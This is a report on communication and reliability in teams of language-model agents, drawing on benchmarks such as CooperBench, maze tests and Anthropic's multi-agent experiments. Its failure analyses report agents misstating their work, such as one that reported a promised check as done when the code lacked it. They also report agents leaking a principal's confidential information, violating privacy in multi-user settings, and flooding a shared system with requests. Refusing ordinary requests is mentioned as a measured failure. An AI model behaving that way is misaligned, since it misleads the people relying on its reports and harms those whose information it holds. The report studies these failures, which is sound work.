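# Communication and uncertainty sharing between language-model agents: when collaboration is reliable

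## What agents send each other and what reliable collaboration means

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with its own instructions and, usually, tools such as a file reader or a web browser. At each step the model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action and receives the result. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides each step into retrieving from memory, reasoning, planning, acting through a tool and writing the outcome back to memory. Developers now often put several agents on one task and let them exchange messages, hoping that the team will get through more material, or make fewer mistakes, than one agent would. Often the team does worse, largely because of what the messages contain.

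A model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context: the instructions, the conversation, the tool results and its own notes from the current session. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) calls this context working memory. Its size is limited, which is one reason to use a team of agents. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that inspect different files because the repository, the folder that holds all of a program's code, is too large for any single context.

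Suppose two agents are adding a refund button to a web shop, and each has read a different half of its repository. The payments agent has read the refund function, which expects an amount in cents. The orders agent has read the code that stores order totals in dollars. Neither half contains a mistake, but if the orders agent passes a stored total straight to the refund function, a customer who paid 40 dollars gets 40 cents back.

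A message is text from one agent that software places in another agent's context. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026), a test of paired coding agents, passed messages through a small database and added them to the recipient's prompt at its next step. Code that the payments agent has read stays in its own context unless it copies some of it into a message. The two agents may also have a shared workspace that both can read and write, such as a common folder or a list of open tasks. The orders agent could then read the refund function itself instead of relying on what the payments agent says about it. Some teams add an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code describes subagents that report back to a main agent, and agent teams whose members message each other directly and coordinate through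 a shared task list. In both arrangements, every agent has its own context.

### Three things called a protocol

A protocol is a set of rules for an exchange, and those rules can cover three things. Delivery rules concern whether a message reaches the right agent intact. Rules about form and order might require each message to name its sender and each request to be answered with an agreement or a refusal. Rules about meaning concern what the content refers to and what it commits the sender to. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 published protocols along roughly these lines in *Beyond Message Passing*. They judged that 13 explicitly support delivery, but only a handful explicitly provide ways to clarify a request, keep a shared context or check that an interpretation is right.

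In the refund case, the payments agent might write: "The refund function is ready. Call it with the order total." The message arrives, fits the agreed format and answers a question the orders agent asked. But the refund is a hundred times too small, because the orders agent passes the total in dollars and the function takes cents.

Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, give the example of a request for "a flight to New York", which any receiving program can parse but which doesn't specify the airport. They also measured how much it helps to add a rule about what messages mean to a rule about their order. On questions with several valid readings, a Claude Sonnet model was right 35% of the time when it had to guess and 44% when it was free to ask a clarifying question. It reached 52% with a procedure that compared each question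 with a list of its possible readings and sent a query whenever more than one fitted. When they kept the procedure but removed the list, on a smaller sample, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, compared with 33% for guessing, so the back-and-forth alone added almost nothing there. On flight bookings the list made no difference to accuracy, presumably because a missing airline is easy to notice without it. The queries were answered by a script that was always right, which inflates the accuracy of every version that asks.

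*CooperBench* shows the same gap between levels in coding tasks. Khatua and colleagues gave each of two agents a different feature to build in the same repository, in separate workspaces, and let them message each other freely. Messages reduced merge conflicts, which are overlapping edits that software cannot combine, but did not significantly raise the share of tasks solved. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. The agents told each other where they would edit, down to line numbers, but in one case that Khatua and colleagues examined closely, they never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

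*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the content of messages caused failures, while replacing the delivery mechanism with a direct relay did not systematically change outcomes.

### Three kinds of team

What a message can add depends on who holds what, and on whose behalf.

Talk among copies of an agent that all receive the same material adds no information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves this in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single agents given equal resources. The agents compute their messages from the shared material plus chance, so the transcript cannot contain more evidence than that material did. Copies can still help, because a model often improves with more computation on the same evidence, but that computation can go into separate attempts instead of talk. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked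 results by Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and test. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote over the answers those five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time.

Copies can therefore lead to waste, and also to conformity, where an agent gives up a right answer. A simple mathematical model from *PACE* shows when this lowers accuracy. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$, so expected accuracy moves towards $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$ that is 75%, so the same discussion rule helps agents that start at 60% accuracy and harms agents that start at 85%. The model ignores how many peers are right, which presumably affects real agents.

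The refund team has split information, meaning that each agent sees only part of what the task needs. Messages can therefore add evidence that the receiver lacks, but an agent may be unable to tell from its own part which fact the other one needs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example in which three coins are tossed and the task is to determine whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing any two coins leaves a 50% chance of either answer, while seeing all three settles it. The cents-and-dollars error is of this type because nothing in either half of the information looks suspicious. A team with split information can fail at any of four steps: disclosing the right fact, transmitting it, combining it with the other facts, and interpreting it correctly.

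*CooperBench* tests a mild version of this problem, because both agents could read the starting code and lacked only each other's assignment and edits. But pairs built on GPT-5 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, solved about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent given both assignments. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, one agent clearly announced its work, but its partner proceeded as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent broke a commitment. For example, one agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not verify the report because it had no access to the other workspace. In the remaining 26%, the communication itself broke down, such as when a direct question got no answer.

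Agents that serve different users, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, also hold different information, but they should keep some of it private. A negotiator's job may include withholding facts, which would be a failure in the refund team. The typical failures here are leaks of private facts, breaches of the user's limits, false statements that nobody checks, and records that disagree afterwards. Shekkizhar and colleagues examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked in its own sealed environment, usually for a separate person or organisation. No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The outcome was also a poor guide to conduct in one case, where a vendor's agent and a client's agent filed matching settlements of 24,000 dollars and passed all ten outcome checks, although the vendor's agent had earlier disclosed the confidential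 cause of the service failure.

Agents can't solve the problem of leaks by refusing to respond. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which tests whether an agent stays loyal to one user when dealing with outsiders, also counts refusing that user's ordinary requests as a failure. Having one agent serve everyone doesn't remove the conflict between users either. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models serving several users at once failed to keep stable priorities when the users' aims clashed, and violated privacy more as the exchange went on.

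### What a stated probability means

Before hearing from its partner, the orders agent cannot tell whether the refund function takes cents or dollars. It is uncertain only in the sense that its evidence leaves both answers open. It can pick one and hide its uncertainty, or it can send a probability report, which attaches a number to a claim, such as "dollars, 70%".

An agent's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often such claims turn out right. If an agent makes 100 claims at 70% confidence and about 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only 50 are right and underconfident if 90 are. Shi and colleagues write the condition for a full set of possible actions as $\Pr(a^* = a \mid \hat{p}) = \hat{p}(a)$, which means that when the agent reports $\hat{p}$, each action $a$ is correct with the probability that $\hat{p}$ gives it. If claims made at 70%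 are right only half the time, an orders agent that trusts the 70% may skip a check that a 50% chance of error would have justified, such as asking for the function's first ten lines.

The count has to cover many claims. An agent that is right 70% of the time will get 5 or fewer out of 10 such claims right about 15% of the time, so a low score on ten claims shows little. The same agent would be very unlikely to get only 50 out of 100 right, provided the claims are roughly independent.

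Calibration also doesn't measure how much an agent has found out. In the mazes that Shi and colleagues used, the correct next move was down or right 97% of the time, with the two about equally common. An agent that reported those long-run frequencies at every step would be calibrated without having looked at the maze. A report can also be calibrated on its own but miscalibrated given what the other agent has just sent, so Shi and colleagues use a stricter standard, conversation calibration, for exchanges.

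### Reliability over repeated runs

In this report, a team's reliability means how often it succeeds over repeated runs of the same task, compared with a single agent that has the same information and budget.

The repetition matters because runs with the same setup can give different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, ten for each setting. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even with the model's sampling temperature at zero, which is meant to remove chance. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended in different solution strategies.

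An average over many problems hides most of this, so Bjarnason and colleagues also report two bounds. If an agent solved a problem in $c$ of $m$ runs, the chance that $k$ runs drawn from those $m$ all succeeded is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k},$$

and the chance that at least one did is $\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. Take a problem solved in 7 of 10 runs. Any five of those runs include a success, but only one set of five in twelve consists entirely of successes. Averaged over all problems, one of their agents solved 34.4% on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% on all five. If every problem had carried the same 34.4% chance, the last figure would have been about 0.5%, so the agent was dependable on some problems and gambling on others. A single run cannot separate the two groups. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026)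 found the same mixture in another test, where an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs and only 12 of them every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task and later 0.10 on the same task.

One good run is therefore weak evidence. A team that succeeds a quarter of the time, like the *CooperBench* pairs, will succeed in one demonstration out of four. Even 15 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 51% to 91%. Ranking two systems takes even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one programming task, and found that results typically varied more between identical runs than average results did between pairings. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the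 time. They estimate that settling the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. All these measurements of run-to-run variation come from agents working alone. In a team, every member varies in this way and the timing of messages adds further variation, so teams probably need at least as many runs.

A single agent has equal information when it receives everything the team members hold between them. In the refund task, that agent gets both halves of the repository. The collaboration gap is how far the team's score falls below the single agent's.

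Equal resource use is harder to define. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six things that a comparison might hold equal: reasoning text, total text, money, elapsed time, number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No design equalises all six, so the evaluator has to declare which ones count before seeing the results. A team can be credited with a gain only if the single agent was allowed at least as much of the declared resources as the team used. Many published comparisons set a team against one attempt by one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took 123 comparisons in which the team had beaten a single attempt and replaced that attempt with several by the same kind of agent. The team's advantage vanished or reversed in 53 of them.

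## Deciding whether to divide a task among several agents

Before dividing a task among several agents, developers can ask four questions in order. Can the work be split into pieces that agents can finish independently? How often do the agents have to fit their pieces together? How easily can a person or a program check the results? Would one agent do as well with the same number of tokens? Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.

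The refund task is fairly easy to divide. The payments code and the orders code interact only through the call to the refund function, and a test that refunds a 40-dollar order would reveal any confusion between cents and dollars in seconds. But if the whole repository fits into one agent's context, that agent can see which unit each part uses, and dividing the task would only add a chance of error.

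### Whether the work comes apart

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six tests. It covered 260 combinations of model, structure and test, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which date from 2025. In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In orchestrator teams, the orchestrator also checked the other agents' work. In debating teams, every agent exchanged messages with all the others over several rounds. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents. Each structure got the same prompts, tools and total budget, which team members shared and which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

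The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Test | Task | One agent | Orchestrator team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | orchestrator, 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information across websites | 31.8 | 31.9 | debating, 34.7 |
| WorkBench | office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | debating, 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported software faults | 52.2 | 50.6 | hybrid, 51.1 |
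| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | separate, 35.0 |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | hybrid, 34.6 |

The finance tasks suit a team because their parts barely depend on each other. One agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their reports. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into a grid and crafts the wall in three turns. The orchestrator team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, even though the lookup is instant and every agent could see the inventory.

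Part of the loss on PlanCraft probably comes from the small budget of 4,800 tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which left about 670 tokens per turn. An orchestrator team took 27.7 turns, with about 170 tokens for each, and a hybrid team took 44.3, with about 110. Current agents often use millions of tokens on a task, so a team today might lose less, but it would still gain nothing from splitting up three short steps.

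Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. In their regression, the effect of a larger team is $0.040 - 0.236P$, where $P$ is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The statistical evidence is too weak to call this threshold a law.

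The figure of 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figure of 0.236 was no longer significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for all their data coming from six tests. The result that held up is that teams score well on tests where one agent scores well, which is a different and less surprising claim. On the two software tests, the rule fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, though each of those scores rests on only 20 tasks. The rule fails on WorkBench, where the debating team scored 3.5 points higher than a single agent that already scored 62.9%. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement, but whether a team can improve on it depends on the structure of the task. One agent scores almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet an orchestrator team gained 28 points on one and lost 7 on the other.

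Searching for security holes is even easier to divide than financial analysis, because one agent missing a bug doesn't affect what another agent finds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2026 in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all the agents had the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's reports, and a separate arbiter agent decided which finds were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned agents that could not communicate to different sections of the code.

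With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 100,000 and 310,000 tokens per vulnerability, respectively. But the independent agents were told to stay in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the team's finds were outside them. Within the core directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability.

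Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. The team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, in code that it was free to search, so a developer who wants coverage has reason to run both the team and the independent agents. Anthropic reports that the team's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. It is hard to say how much the forum contributed to this, because the team also chose where to look and ran for longer. A comparison with independent agents given the same freedom and budget would have been more informative. The choice of model clearly mattered, since a forum team built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

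### How often the parts must fit together

For a harder test, Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a browser. They had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository, so one agent's change could break another's work. Anthropic tried three prompts. The plainest told the agents to form teams and cooperate. Another prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the interface or learn the rules.

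Anthropic measured cooperation in two ways. The first was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the team merged into the main version. The second, code sharing, was the average proportion of each of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with each file weighted by how much of it the agent wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and a quarter of another would score 0.15.

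Results varied far more between model generations than between prompts. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files but merged few of their changes, and the merged share fell steeply as teams grew. At 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of the pull requests they opened, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while working in files that other agents had written.

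Anthropic describes the agents that kept to their own files as hardly working together, which may be too harsh. Giving each agent its own files is an ordinary way to avoid conflicts, and it does no harm when the files are mostly unrelated. It fails when one file relies on another and the agents don't discuss how, as with the refund function. Neither measure detects that kind of failure, and since every game was poor, a high merged share is weak evidence that the parts worked together. Anthropic also doesn't report a game built by a single agent, so the experiment shows which teams coordinated better but not whether using a team was a good idea.

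The number of pairs of agents that might have to agree grows faster than the team, from 45 pairs with ten agents to 3,160 with 80. When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and orchestrator teams built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of about eight were most efficient for web development, with each agent using the fewest tokens. But total token use kept rising as the team grew, and tokens per agent don't measure whether the application works.

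### What checking each handoff is worth

Suppose a task passes through ten handoffs, each building on the last, and each handoff succeeds 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them later, the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

Errors accumulate over dependent steps even when one agent does them all, so a team's low success rate is not in itself a reason to avoid dividing a task. The comparison depends on how much error the handoffs add. Suppose an agent does each step correctly 97% of the time, and its message conveys what the next agent needs 98% of the time. Each step of the team's chain then succeeds about 95% of the time, and a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time. One agent that does all ten steps without sending messages would succeed about 74% of the time.

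Now add a check after every step, and let the agent redo the step once if the check rejects it. Let $p$ be the chance that a step is right, $c$ the share of wrong results that the check rejects, and $f$ the share of right results that it rejects by mistake. If the second attempt is as good as the first, the step ends up right with probability

$$p + p(1-p)(c-f).$$

A perfect check, which catches every error ($c = 1$) and raises no false alarms ($f = 0$), increases the success rate of each step from 95% to 99.75% and that of the ten-step chain from 60% to about 98%. If the check catches only 80% of errors, still with no false alarms, the chain succeeds 89% of the time. A reviewer that rejects correct and incorrect work at the same rate uses extra compute without improving the success rate.

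Coding agents that review code may be close to that last case. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents requests drawn from 140 open-source projects, both singly and in chains of 20 where each request built on the one before. The agents completed on average 95% of the single requests but only 51% of the chained ones. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, and when those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When Gupta asked them whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. If half of the implementations were wrong, then $c - f = 0.06$, which would raise the chain of ten from 60% to 62%.

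Gupta also tested telling an agent from outside when a request had failed and giving it one round to fix the mistake. Completion in the chains rose from 51% to 59%. This gain is much smaller than the formula predicts for a perfect check, presumably because an agent that has just failed at a request is more likely than average to fail at it again. A developer should therefore measure how often repairs succeed as well as how many errors the check catches.

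Giving the repair or the review to another copy of the same model may not help much, because copies tend to act alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told a team to make something impressive, over half of the agents built either ray tracers, which simulate light, or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

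When five reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 30% of the time, all five miss it 0.24% of the time if they are independent and 30% of the time if they always act alike. Copies of one model fall in between, and agents with different instructions and histories probably come closer to independence. Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models in a preliminary trial of 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member.

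Similarity also causes trouble when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

Team structure affects who catches an error. Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and orchestrator teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Failure rates differed much less, averaging 63% for separate agents, 54% for orchestrator teams and 53% for single agents. The amplification factor also did not significantly predict success once the regression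 controlled for the other measures.

Orchestrators did reduce some kinds of mistakes. Agents failed to use previously established facts in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2%. But coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, were more common in hybrid teams, where agents had an orchestrator and could also message each other directly. The rate was 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in teams with only an orchestrator.

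### Whether one agent would do as well

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so any gain may come from the extra tokens. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, cite Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance of its multi-agent research system. They then chose a task that looks suitable for a team, building a whole program from a specification. They compared a single agent with a main agent that could give parts of the work to as many as 20 subagents at once.

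On 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two tests, using subagents increased the share of hidden checks the program passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent scored at least as well.

In one of the two tests, using a team helped more on hard tasks, and Lyu and colleagues investigated why. One of these tasks was to rebuild a database tool called atlas, with a working copy of the original available for comparison. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped once its own checks passed, but it passed only 47% of the hidden checks, while the team passed 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to try every function of the original before starting and to compare the results before finishing, it passed 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. Most of the team's advantage on this task therefore came from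 checking more. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added 2 percentage points.

Teams compare better with single agents on very long runs. On three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues made both setups continue for up to 20 hours of agent time, and the team eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except where the team's code broke. The single agent had built up a long conversation and kept making small edits to the same code with little effect. Restarting it with an empty conversation, which doesn't require a team, sped up early progress on all three tasks. The rest of the gap seems to depend on how the agents organised their code. The team won clearly on a task where the single agent had put nearly everything into one file, but the gap was small or reversed where the single agent had written separate modules.

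The choice also depends on how much a developer values time. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on 50 web applications, running each setup once. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort rose from 77.6% to 84.9% with a team. At maximum effort, a single Sol agent reached 89%, but it took 38 minutes per application, compared with the team's 12, and cost $4.82, compared with $3.07. A developer in a hurry could reasonably choose the team. Claude Opus 5.5's score did not improve significantly with a team, and the team took longer because its main agent ran builders and testers in successive waves.

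More time does not always let a team match a single agent either. *The Cost of Coordination* tested pairs of agents running GPT-4o, a much older model, on situation puzzles, in which players question a host to work out the story behind a strange event. The pairs were less accurate than single agents. About 47% of the loss arose because the agents talked to each other instead of questioning the host. Doubling the time did not change the ratio of the pairs' accuracy to that of single agents.

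Developers have drawn similar conclusions from practice. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 post by the company Cognition AI titled *Don't build multi-agents*. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises many business customers to merge their subagents into one main agent that loads instructions and tools when it needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, that design frequently beat subagents on quality, and often on cost and speed. Many companies had given each department its own agent. One had a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer service, which slowed replies and made a consistent tone hard to maintain.

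According to *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), on the German trade site KIberblick, the same article warns that every handoff is a summary that loses detail, and that departments test their own agents while nobody measures the overall result. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its earlier team. This evidence agrees with the controlled comparisons but carries less weight, because it is a supplier's experience with selected projects and Anthropic does not name the customer.

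The counterargument in favour of teams is that a single agent has limited context and several agents can search in parallel. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that is adding a feature to a large repository and needs to know how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can read the code and return a short answer, leaving the main agent's context free for the feature. This handoff is fairly safe because the main agent knows what it needs to find out. A subagent could equally well answer "Which unit does the refund function take?", provided the orders agent thinks to ask.

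The programmer Simon Willison long doubted that using several agents was worth the complication. He changed his mind after reading how Anthropic built its research tool, in which agents explore different leads at the same time (Willison, 2025). In *Building an internal agent*, the engineer behind lethain recalls often thinking that subagents were necessary but finding a more natural alternative each time. The engineer eventually used them in workflows controlled by ordinary code.

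Anthropic advises using subagents only when an overfull context measurably lowers a single agent's performance, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. Running a single agent on the whole task, with a prompt to check its work and a fresh session when it stalls, shows whether the first situation applies. If the agent still fails for lack of context or time, a team addresses the cause, but if it misunderstands the task, several copies will probably misunderstand it too.

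## Measuring what a team loses when information is split

The collaboration gap is the difference in performance between a team and a single agent that sees everything. Developers can use it to measure how much performance is lost by dividing a task, but it is uninformative for the many tasks that don't suit this comparison.

### Building a fair test

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for such a task. One is that the single agent should solve it nearly every time. If it succeeds in only 10% of runs, the team can't fall more than 10 percentage points behind, so a team that communicates badly looks almost as good as one that communicates well.

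Neither half of the information should be enough on its own to complete the task. If the payments agent in the refund task could also read how the shop stores its order totals, it would convert dollars to cents itself, and the team would succeed even if the agents never exchanged a useful message.

A program should score the answer by fixed rules. To test the refund button, the program could refund a 40-dollar order and check that the customer gets 4,000 cents.

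Finally, there should be several reasonable ways to describe the material. For example, the rows and columns of a grid can be numbered from 0 or 1, and a position can give the row or the column first. Without such choices, one agent could paste its half into a message, and the other could then work alone with all the material.

Let $s_{\text{solo}}$ be the single agent's average score and $s_{\text{team}}$ the team's. Then

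$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{team}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{team}}}{s_{\text{solo}}}.$$

If an agent with the whole repository gets the refund button right in 95% of runs and the pair does so in 60%, the gap is 35 percentage points. The loss is 35/95, or about 37% of what the single agent achieves. On a harder task where the single agent succeeds in 50% of runs and the pair in 15%, the gap is again 35 points but the loss is 70%. The gap measures how many more runs will fail, and the loss makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty. The loss becomes erratic when the single agent rarely succeeds, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance differences.

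Both setups need many runs. With 100 runs of each, a measured gap of 0.35 has a margin of error of about 0.11 at the 95% confidence level. With 20 runs of each, the true gap could be from about 0.1 to 0.6.

A useful third setup gives one agent both halves as separate documents, which it has to merge without a partner. If that agent does worse than one given a single complete document, merging is itself hard. Any further drop when two agents each hold one half comes from having to collaborate through messages.

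### Half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on six-by-six mazes drawn in text symbols, with a shortest route of about seven to nine steps. A program made two copies of each maze and hid a random half of the cells in each, so that together the copies showed the whole maze. The two agents, each with one copy, talked freely for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. A separate model, GPT-4.1, extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program compared it with the maze. The program tried many ways of numbering the cells, so that no pair lost points for using an unusual convention.

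The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the agents covered. If the shortest route has eight steps and the last valid position is two steps from the goal, the score is 0.75. This measure is generous because it gives credit for incomplete routes. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1% of runs, and two copies of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.55 but reached it in 23%.

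Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 100 runs per setup. Half solved nearly every maze alone when they had the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to merge two partial maps. Almost all did worse again when two copies of the same model each held one partial map and had to talk.

The size of the drop varied widely. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, so GPT-5 had almost no gap on these mazes, and Davidson and colleagues attributed its few failures to route extraction. Two copies of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller version, scored 0.38. Distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, generally had the largest drops.

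In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same position, so the mismatch wasn't apparent at first. The second agent reported a wall at (1,2). The first agent's map showed an open path there, but the agent apologised, accepted the wall and favoured (2,1), where the wall actually was. As with the cents and dollars, both agents had correct information but used the same notation for different things.

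Stronger models often prevented this with their first message. In one conversation, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 began by listing every cell it could see, stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, and asking about two particular cells. GPT-4.1-mini began with the cells around the start and suggested that each agent share what it saw there. Across 53 pairings of models, runs in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while runs in which they went step by step averaged 0.47. Planning ahead requires at least one agent to know both maps. This is a correlation, and stronger models both plan more and make fewer mistakes, but the link remained after Davidson and colleagues controlled for model strength.

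The opening also mattered when the two agents ran different models. When o3 was paired with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88. When GPT-4.1-mini began by proposing a single move, o3 tended to copy that style by proposing the next move instead of sharing its map.

Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini took its place. That message raised the score substantially, even though o3 had seen only half of the map and could not have given away the route. Replacing a weak agent with o3 partway through helped less the longer the two weak agents had already been talking.

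However, the stronger model is not always the better choice to go first. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash together scored 0.77 when Pro began and 0.85 when Flash began. That difference is within the margin of error, but Pro also tended to write short messages. A developer should probably give the first turn to whichever agent describes its information most fully.

Some of the low scores are artefacts. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48, partly because they sometimes split up and explored the maze separately, which the instructions arguably allowed but the scoring could not handle. Cohere's Command models sometimes announced success too early, which ended the run. Shi and colleagues also use mazes, but their agents send probabilities instead of proposing moves.

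### Which tasks lose most

Sun and colleagues applied the same method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, and ran each combination 50 times. The table gives scores averaged over all the models.

| Type of task | Example | One agent, complete information | One agent, two separate halves | Two agents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | finding a route through one-way streets | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
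| Relational | working out who is whose ancestor | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraints | scheduling meetings across time zones | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

The losses are averages over the individual combinations, so they differ slightly from losses calculated from the average scores. All 11 models lost most on the spatial tasks and least on the constraint tasks. A single agent given the information in two separate halves did almost as well as one given complete information, so merging the halves was fairly easy. Between 80 and 86% of the gap appeared only when two agents had to merge the halves through messages.

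One explanation for the order is that a single wrong step ruins the rest of a route, while a mistake about one ancestor leaves the other answers intact. But Sun and colleagues expected errors to spread through the constraint tasks too, and those tasks had the smallest losses. The scoring may also contribute, because most route tasks give credit only for the moves before an agent's first mistake, whereas the scheduling task gives credit for every correctly placed meeting. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of how well different kinds of real work suit a team.

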